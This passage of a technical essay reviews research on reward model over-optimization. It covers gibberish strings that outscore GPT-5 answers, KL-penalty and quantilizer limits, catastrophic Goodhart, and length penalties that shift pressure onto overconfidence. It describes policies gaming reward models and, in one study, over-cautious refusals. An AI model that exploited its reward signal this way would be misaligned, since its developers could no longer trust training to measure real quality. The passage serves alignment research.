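One weakness of the comparison with GPT-5 is that the search optimized the gibberish for each reward model's score, while GPT-5 wrote its answers without such optimization. A fair comparison would require optimizing fluent answers just as hard and seeing which kind of text scored higher. The true maximum could conceivably be a fluent answer that nobody has found.

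A fluent answer is unlikely to match the gibberish on the Llama-based model, because it would need to score about 26 points above GPT-5's average. A match is quite possible on the Qwen-based model. In two examples that Zhang and colleagues print from that model, the gibberish scored 20.75 against 18.50 for GPT-5's answer, and 15.56 against 14.38. Drawing a few dozen answers from GPT-5 and keeping the best might well close gaps this small.

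The Llama-based model therefore passes the first test as well as any reward model could without a complete search. The Qwen-based model probably gives some gibberish answers high scores, but the evidence doesn't show that gibberish scores highest.

The results also bear on the second test, whether search reliably ends at an extreme. All four searches found gibberish that outscored the great majority of GPT-5's answers. Gibberish was expected, since the searches were run outside natural language. The consistently high scores are more informative, because the two reward models started from different language models and the two versions of the search differed. There is also reason to expect such scores, because raters' comparisons fix the scores only of text similar to what the raters read. For other text, the score depends on how the network happens to generalize, and among so many strings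 some are likely to score far too high.

### Why random gibberish scores badly

Reward models don't seem to overrate text simply because it is unfamiliar. The random strings averaged −3.42 on the Llama-based model, and none of them beat GPT-5's answer.

The search started from gibberish that scored even worse. In the second version, outputs averaged −18.15 before training, and only 1.1% beat GPT-5's answer. Training then raised the average by about 62 points. The outputs made no more sense after training than before, so the whole increase came from finding strings that the reward model scores too highly.

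A rough calculation shows how random strings can typically score so badly even though the best ones score so well. For each prompt, the highest and lowest of the eight random strings were 1.83 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 if the scores follow a normal distribution. GPT-5's average was 20.9 points above that of the random strings, or more than 32 standard deviations. If the normal distribution held that far out, about one random string in 10^231 would score at least as well as GPT-5, which is too rare to find by random sampling. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^10,460 strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than 10^10,000 of them would score that well.

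These figures only illustrate the argument, because real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from their average. The average score of random strings is almost no guide to the highest score that gibberish can reach, so low scores on random text are weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize against.

The high scores also depended on nearly the whole string. Zhang and colleagues cut the outputs from the first version of the search to shorter lengths and scored them again on the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average. At 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, well below GPT-5's, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. In length inflation, by contrast, each extra sentence adds a little to the score. If the model had learned to reward certain fragments in general, the score should have risen steadily as they accumulated.

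### Does a wider search make it worse?

The fourth test asks whether the score keeps rising as the search grows while people judge the answers worse. Half of this is certain in advance. If every string in a smaller set A also belongs to a larger set B, then

max r over A ≤ max r over B,

so adding options can never lower the highest score available. Whether the winning answers get worse is a question for experiments.

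Arranged by the number of possible strings, the searches seem to show just that.

| Answer length | Reward model | Possible strings | Highest scorers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | Ten models | 128,000 or 256,000 | Usually "love" |
| 2–3 tokens | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Up to 10^16 | A fitting word with asterisks |
| About 20 tokens | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | About 10^108 | Broken sentences about love |
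| Up to 2,048 tokens | Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | More than 10^10,000 | Gibberish |

The last row differs from the others in prompts, reward model and search method, as well as in size. Christian and colleagues used a few short questions about the best and worst things ever, while Zhang and colleagues used 100 varied prompts and a different reward model. The optimizer that produced the broken sentences could use any token, including the programming terms that make up much of the gibberish, and still ended up with text about love. The search for gibberish, by contrast, could not have returned a good answer.

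The first three rows offer a cleaner comparison because they all include the 2-billion-parameter model. Its best score rose from 4.56 for one token to about 9 for two or three tokens and 9.68 for about 20, while the highest-scoring answer went from good to badly written. This is a mild form of the pattern that the fourth test is meant to detect. But the prompt for the longest answers no longer included the request for a single word, and no group of people judged the results.

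The training run that produced the highest-scoring gibberish was not over-optimization in the usual sense, where quality falls as the score rises. Its score rose by 62 points, but its outputs were worthless from the start, so their quality could not fall.

The gibberish is better evidence about the other kind of wider search, in which a system gains new options, as Yudkowsky's machine does when it becomes able to build molecular faces. Text outside natural language is a comparable set of new options for a reward model. The Llama-based model ranks ordinary answers well, but it scores some gibberish far above the answers that GPT-5 wrote. Ordinary training rarely reaches such strings because it starts from fluent text and usually penalizes a policy for moving away from it.

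A direct experiment would use one reward model, one set of prompts and one search method that can produce any text. Researchers could run the search with length limits of 1, 3, 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens, then ask people to judge the highest-scoring text at each limit. If those texts changed from sensible answers to gibberish as the limit rose, the reward model would pass the fourth test without the complications of comparing separate studies.

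The shortened strings already provide a small part of this evidence. They suggest that a search limited to 20 tokens, or even 1,000, would not have found the gibberish that fools the Llama-based model. However, the search had optimized those strings to score well at full length, and a search limited to short strings might have found different ones that work just as well.

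## How hard training pushes on the reward model

Models trained with RLHF ramble but seldom write gibberish like the strings that Zhang and colleagues found, even when their reward model would score such strings higher. This is mainly because the RLHF objective penalizes an exploit more heavily the less probable it was before training.

### The best policy the objective allows

For a given prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward R(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. Define

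π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the result as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model gives the prior probability of each answer and the reward acts as evidence.

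The best policy is therefore the reference model with its answers reweighted. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 5 × 10^21 when β is 0.02. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number.

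### What an exploit costs

Suppose that ordinary answers to a prompt all score about the same, and that answers containing a certain exploit score ΔR points more. If the reference model gives such answers a total probability of p, their odds under the best policy are

p / (1 − p) · exp(ΔR/β).

When p is small, the exploit displaces ordinary answers if p > exp(−ΔR/β), or equivalently if −ln p < ΔR/β. Here −ln p is the KL divergence needed to switch to the exploit, and ΔR/β is the most divergence that the extra reward can offset. Both are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

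Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with β set to 0.02, using the same reward model that scored gibberish 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers. At that β, a gain of 26.3 points offsets the penalty on 26.3 / 0.02, or 1,315, nats of divergence from the reference model. A token adds about 11.8 nats if the reference model gives it the same probability as every other token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The gain therefore offsets the penalty for about 112 such tokens, while the gibberish ran to as many as 2,048 tokens.

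| Exploit | Cost in nats | Gain needed when β is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| An answer length that the reference model reaches 1% of the time | 4.6 | 0.09 points |
| A phrase that it uses in one answer in a million | 13.8 | 0.28 points |
| 112 wholly unpredictable tokens | About 1,315 | 26.3 points |
| 2,048 wholly unpredictable tokens | About 24,000 | About 480 points |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.09 points means that raters choose the longer answer 52% of the time. At the optimum, this slight preference is enough to raise a length that used to occur in one of every hundred answers to half of all answers. Gibberish would become common only if the reward model's error were enormous, and even 26 points isn't enough for 2,048 random tokens.

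Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, optimized strings of about 133 tokens for a high score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Llama 2's chat version assigned the best string a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly −10 nats per token. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.02, that string would have to score 27 points above ordinary answers to displace them, but it scored only two or three points above their average.

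### Where the calculation can mislead

Repetition greatly reduces the penalty for gibberish, because a language model that has just read the same fragment several times will usually predict another copy. Suppose a policy writes 20 unpredictable tokens, which incur a penalty of 235 nats, then repeats them until it reaches 2,048 tokens. If the reference model gives each repeated token a 90% probability, the repetition adds only about 214 nats. The total penalty is about 450 nats, or 9 points of reward, which is well within the budget. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found did contain repeated fragments. Its actual penalty depends on its probability under a normal reference model, which one could measure directly.

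Training has produced predictable gibberish that incurs little KL penalty. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course illustrates over-optimized models with an output that is just the word "Javascript" repeated. The KL penalty therefore guards less well against predictable nonsense than against unpredictable nonsense.

The table also gives the nats needed for a single string, whereas the optimum depends on the combined probability of every string that works. As a rough guide to how much this matters, the normal distribution used earlier for random strings puts the average score of the best gibberish about 74 standard deviations above the mean. If the distribution held that far out, a random string would score that well with a probability of about e^−2,700. Even if the reference model wrote only random tokens, all such strings together would take about 2,700 nats, twice the budget.

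The training algorithm also changes the budget. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, but does not rescale the KL penalty to match. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a β of 0.02 works like a β of 0.06, and the budget for gibberish falls from 1,315 nats to about 440. As the scores of the policy's answers become more similar, the standard deviation shrinks and the effective penalty weakens.

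Real training stops well short of the optimum. It can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. A run of 600 steps with 512 answers per step produces about 307,000 answers, so an exploit with a starting probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not turn up by chance. The policy can reach it only through a series of small changes that each raise the score.

A policy can reach padding through a series of small gains, since each added sentence can raise the score a little. It probably can't reach the gibberish this way, because the strings that Zhang and colleagues shortened scored well only near their full length. A policy moving from fluent text towards those strings would probably lose points before it gained any. In the runs by Lamparth and colleagues that had no added length penalty, the policy's accuracy on factual questions stayed at its starting level through 600 steps,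 so it evidently kept writing intelligible answers to them.

### Watching quality rise and fall

The optimum shows where training is heading but not how quality changes along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

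The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the following curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Both formulas are empirical fits, and the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

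The best-of-n formula did pass a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Best-of-n moves the policy by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

so those two values of n correspond to about 6 and 10 nats. Choosing among 60,000 answers is therefore a mild search by the standards of gibberish. It also can't make any particular answer more than 60,000 times as likely as before, because the chance that an answer appears among n attempts is at most n times its original probability.

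One riddle from the experiment, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows what this search finds. The proxy in this example had only 12 million parameters.

| Number of answers | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a description of swirling debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole, drilled to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
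| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The later answers are worse than "a sponge", but they are still recognizable attempts at the riddle. The gold model is also an imperfect judge, since it preferred the pothole to the sponge and most people would not. Gold scores for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only when Gao and colleagues average over many questions.

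### What the fall in the gold score means

A proxy that is merely noisy would not produce such a curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for high gold scores and partly for positive noise. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half a point for each point gained on the proxy, so it lags behind the proxy but never falls.

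Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extrapolation error, meaning that optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

On Yudkowsky's fourth test, these curves are good evidence that searching harder eventually makes answers worse, although the judge was a model, not a person. They cover only part of the problem because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition in this experiment, so learned rater bias cannot appear. If real raters prefer confident falsehoods, a curve drawn from their judgements could keep rising while the answers became less accurate. Gao and colleagues describe the absence of rater bias as the main limitation of their setup.

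Lambert describes a design from Anthropic that splits real human comparisons in half, trains a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimizes a policy against one model, and scores the policy with both. A growing gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to the model used for optimization. This method also misses bias the models learn from raters, since both learn from the same pool of raters.

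### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and showed less over-optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

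Gao and colleagues found that over-optimization becomes less severe with larger reward models and with more data. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly cite their paper for the opposite conclusion on both points. Lambert correctly says that larger reward models "turn over later and more gently".

Large reward models can still have extreme maxima. The reward model that scored gibberish so highly has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the proxies or the gold model. The curves describe answers that optimization reached from a fluent starting point. A larger reward model can be more reliable on those answers and still badly misjudge text that ordinary training never reaches.

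Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to over-optimize sooner. They saw a similar pattern with a larger proxy.

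Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits win rates judged by GPT-4 under DPO and similar methods. Smaller models and models held to a smaller KL divergence relied more on simple features such as length. But in these methods the policy also acts as its own reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger policy from that of a better reward model.

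The more recent length experiments had a similar result. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models against one reward model, and only the smaller model's score on a benchmark fell. None of these results suggests that a stronger policy exploits a fixed reward model more. But they cover a narrow range of sizes, and all of the policies are far less capable than the machines in Yudkowsky's forecast. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not.

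### How much optimization the data can support

A developer would like to know in advance where the peak lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference model, informed by M comparisons, can gain at most

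σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Under the first, the gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, which matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly with M. When p is 1, a set of 600 comparisons supports about 7 nats of optimization, and a set of 300,000 supports about 13. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

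A policy that moved entirely to an exploit 1,300 nats away would be about a hundred times further from the reference model than that. But the simplified model can't be used to determine where a real policy should stop. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives information only about the answers compared, while a real reward model can generalize from one answer to similar ones.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted growth. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The team drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Returns from extra data clearly diminish fast, but this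 result hardly distinguishes the predicted formula from a plain logarithm. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's peaks slightly better.

They then replaced best-of-n with the exact optimum derived above, calculated over the same 8,192 answers, and saw the same growth. An ordinary chat model wrote all the answers, so neither method could have selected the kind of gibberish that a search outside natural language finds. They also did not train a policy, so the experiment does not show how a policy's own writing would change over a long training run.

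### Rare answers with enormous scores

The exact optimum exists only if Z(x) is finite. Kwa and colleagues study a case where it is infinite because the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed scores. The chance of exceeding a value then falls more slowly than any exponential. In this case, for any target, some policy has a higher average reward while staying as close to the reference model as one likes.

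Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains about 15 points on average at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Scores above a million are rarer still but average 1.5 million, so a policy needs to produce them only once in 100,000 answers to gain the same 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

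The extra reward comes entirely from those rare answers. If their high scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy is on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Such a policy would look normal in almost every conversation, unlike one that has learned to ramble.

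If the reward model's scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the model's error is also light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random strings, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from Llama's chat version. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for chat answers both looked roughly normal, which implies light tails. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The optimized strings also gave no sign of an exploit that raises reward substantially with little KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats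 of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

This is only partly reassuring about rare answers with enormous scores. A sample of 30,000 strings gives little evidence about strings with a probability of e^−1,340, and the stronger search that found gibberish worth 26 points used another reward model. Any real model can also produce only finitely many answers, because their length is limited, so their scores have a maximum. The practical question is whether any answers have both a high enough score and a high enough probability.

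Light tails also don't explain the fall in the gold score. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the curves that Gao and colleagues measured should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, and that answers with very large errors tend to be bad. Bad luck alone would not produce such a link, but it is similar to the idea in edge instantiation that extreme solutions tend to be bad.

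### Ways of trying less hard

The obvious response to over-optimization is to optimize less, either by stopping training early or by adding a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. They therefore ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

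Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The result is also compatible with Lambert's view that the KL penalty is the main practical tool against over-optimization, since both methods work by keeping the policy near its starting point, without distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

A quantilizer limits optimization in another way. It ranks the reference model's possible answers by score and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 0.01, it chooses from the best-scoring 1% of what the reference model would have written. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as closely related to KL penalties and traces it to Jessica Taylor's 2016 work.

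A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of reference answers can make no answer more than 1/q times as likely as before, however high its score. If gibberish has a reference probability of e^−1,000 and q is 0.001, its new probability is at most about e^−993. The best policy under a KL penalty has no such cap. It multiplies an answer's probability by exp(R/β)/Z, so a large enough error in the reward model can make any answer likely, however improbable it was. Best-of-n is closer to a quantilizer, since it can multiply a probability by at most n.

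A quantilizer would do little about rambling, however. If the longest 1% of answers also receive the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will produce only those answers. It protects well against exploits that the reference model almost never produces, but poorly against those it produces fairly often. The KL penalty has the same weakness.

Yudkowsky's cauldron example shows why it is difficult to specify that a machine should not try so hard. An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold can still flood the room, because the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks. A quantilizer picks among the acceptable plans with probabilities proportional to how likely the reference model is to choose each one. If the reference model very rarely floods rooms, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. The remaining difficulty is finding a reference model whose rare behaviour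 is safe enough.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people may not meet that standard. What people would do in an unfamiliar situation is uncertain, so a good imitator must give some probability to actions they would never take. It should especially avoid ruling out simple ones. Maximizing reward can be simple to describe even when its consequences are disastrous, so a policy could switch to it with only a small increase in KL divergence.

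The argument treats the imitator as an ideal predictor that gives a behaviour needing a 100-bit program a prior probability of about 2^−100. Switching to that behaviour adds at most about 69 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 1.4 points when β is 0.02. More training data helps extremely slowly, because new simple situations keep arising. The repeated "Javascript" is a small example of simple, strange behaviour that incurs little penalty.

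Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released base model. They found that Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and that the trained policy exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though they have no practical way to build one yet.

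A quantilizer would do better in the 100-bit example. With q at 0.001, it could raise a probability of e^−69 only to about e^−62. But this limit covers only one round of selection. If developers use the resulting policy as the reference model for another round, the factors multiply, and ten rounds with q at 0.1 can make an answer 10 billion times as likely. Repeated training with a KL penalty has the same problem if developers measure each round's divergence from the previous round's policy. Yudkowsky required that an optimizer be limited at every stage, and a limit that resets with each model generation does not meet that requirement.

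## What happens when an exploit is patched

Developers usually try to fix a known exploit. They penalize length, filter creature words out of the training data or rewrite the raters' instructions, and then train again. The third test is whether answers then return to normal or go to a different extreme.

Arbital's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy predicts that patching an exploit will lead the system to a different extreme, because whatever made the best option score well usually makes similar options score well too.

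### What a patch does to the best policy

The exact optimum under a KL penalty shows when this should happen. Suppose a patch bans a set of answers B and changes nothing else. The best policy is still the reference model reweighted by reward, so the ban removes B and scales up the rest:

π′(y|x) = π*(y|x) / (1 − π*(B|x)) for every answer y outside B.

When one kind of answer is banned, the probabilities of all the others rise in the same proportion. Suppose the best policy writes padded answers 90% of the time, flattering ones 6% and plain ones 4%. After a ban on padding, it writes flattering answers 60% of the time and plain ones 40%. If the plain answers had been at 6% and the flattering ones at 4%, the same ban would have led to plain answers 60% of the time. Whether a ban works therefore depends on which kind of answer was second most likely. Yudkowsky's prediction also requires that,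 with enough options, the runner-up is usually strange as well.

Most patches penalize a feature instead of banning it. A penalty of λ points per unit of a feature φ multiplies an answer's odds by exp(−λφ/β), whether the answer is good or bad. The penalty can therefore make answers worse even if the reward model has no second exploit. Experiments on patches are hard to interpret largely because harm from the penalty can look the same as harm from a second exploit.

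### A length penalty that cost accuracy

In the most direct experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a fixed Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting from different random seeds.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. Calibration error measures the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

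| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers more confident than wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

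Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so reinforcement learning by itself did not cause the damage. The changes in all four TriviaQA measures are statistically significant at λ = 8 and at or near the edge of significance at λ = 4. The results varied a good deal between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where patching one bias shifts optimization pressure onto a correlated one. In their account, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

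The policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell, while its confidence rose only slightly. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 0.24 without the penalty to 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for 0.04.

It is also unclear whether the reward model supplied the pressure towards confidence. At λ = 8 the penalty subtracts 0.08 points per token, so dropping a five-token hedge gains 0.4 points even if hedging does not affect the reward model's score. That is about twice the effect of raters' dislike of hedging in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. The penalty also more than cancelled length inflation, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. At λ = 4, where length ended close to its starting point, the loss of accuracy was small and uncertain.

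Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained policy's confidence earned it more reward. They suggest comparing the reward model's scores for more and less confident answers of equal length to the same prompt. Higher scores for the more confident answers would support substitution. Otherwise, the result would look more like an ordinary side effect of an overly strong penalty.

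### Other places for the pressure to go

A reward model with one exploit usually has others. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same Skywork model by Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the survey's. The audit tested 17 features by rewriting answers without changing their length. For 10 of them, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the feature, while a language-model judge preferred answers without it. These 10 included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that can no longer gain by padding could learn to use any of these instead, although Wang and colleagues did not train one to test this.

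Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had used to three larger models. A judge's preference for the penalized policy still declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to over-cautious refusals. This resembles the classical prediction more closely, because a refusal is short and abnormal. However, they gave examples of refusals and did not count them with and without the penalty, so the refusals might have appeared anyway.

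Patching one exploit does not push a policy toward every other exploit. In about 14,000 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, so we might expect a length penalty to make a policy more sycophantic. In the Llama experiment, Lamparth and colleagues measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. They found no clear change, with a rate of 58% without a penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. This only partly tests the expectation, because giving in to a challenge is a different kind of sycophancy from taking someone's side.

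Length inflation passes the third test only weakly. Penalizing it has led to other faults, but stated confidence of 0.84 instead of 0.80 is not extreme. The rescaled reward described earlier, which held length almost flat while benchmark scores rose, also shows that a gentler patch need not make answers worse overall.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Developers usually check a patch on a fixed set of prompts and answers, confirming that the reward model no longer scores long answers higher and still picks the better answer in most pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such checks cannot always show whether a bias has gone or moved, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

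Their proof uses a simple model with three features, which one can think of as length L, confidence C and true quality Q. The original reward is L + C + Q, and the patch reduces it to C + Q. In the reference model's answers, the features follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. Training with a KL penalty then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing L from the reward therefore changes the averages by

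change in C = −cov(L, C)/β

change in Q = −cov(L, Q)/β.

The three features are independent in the fixed test set's answers. The patch's effect depends on how these features covary in the reference model's answers, which the test set doesn't show. The proof requires four reference models, with δ a small positive number.

| cov(L, C) | cov(L, Q) | Change in C | Change in Q | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
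| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/(2β) | Success |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | Success with a side effect |
| 1/2 | δ | −1/(2β) | −δ/β | Substitution |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/(2β) | Overcorrection |

All four cases produce identical results on the test set, because the reward model, the patch and the test answers are the same in each.

The third row is an odd example of substitution, since C falls. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another bias as redirection, even an improvement, so their term covers more than the nearest unblocked strategy. The fall in C doesn't weaken the theorem, because replacing 1/2 with −1/2 in the first column makes C rise and leaves the rest of the argument intact. In this model, no second-best strategy replaces the blocked one. Confidence changes only because it varies with length, and the patch would not affect it if the two were unrelated.

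The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. If the test answers are sampled from the reference model, a developer who knows β can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the reference model almost never produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

Developers can learn something from ordinary benchmarks but should not rely on them to approve a patch. Wen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers, trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise. According to Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection performed and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning performed.

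A second theorem shows that measuring the trained policies before and after the patch is enough to classify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to changes in quality and in the other biases. In practice, it is difficult to measure true quality and decide which biases to track. Even a clean result rules out substitution only among the tracked biases, so it can miss one that few people would think to track, such as a bias toward goblins.

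### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in reward models or in methods such as DPO. None reported enough to establish that a fix had removed one bias without changing another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Another 12 reported that the trained policy gave better answers but did not track a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained policy's quality. This lack of evidence does not show that the fixes failed.

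The re-tests covered two fixes for length bias. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve of score against length across a whole set of answers, then subtract it from the scores. *One Bias After Another* compares the reward model's internal activations for long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes the direction that separates them. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the answer it scored highest, with and without each fix.

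The table gives the correlation between length and score among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The win rates compare the answers chosen with each fix with those chosen without it, after correcting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, no fix | Curve subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
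| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

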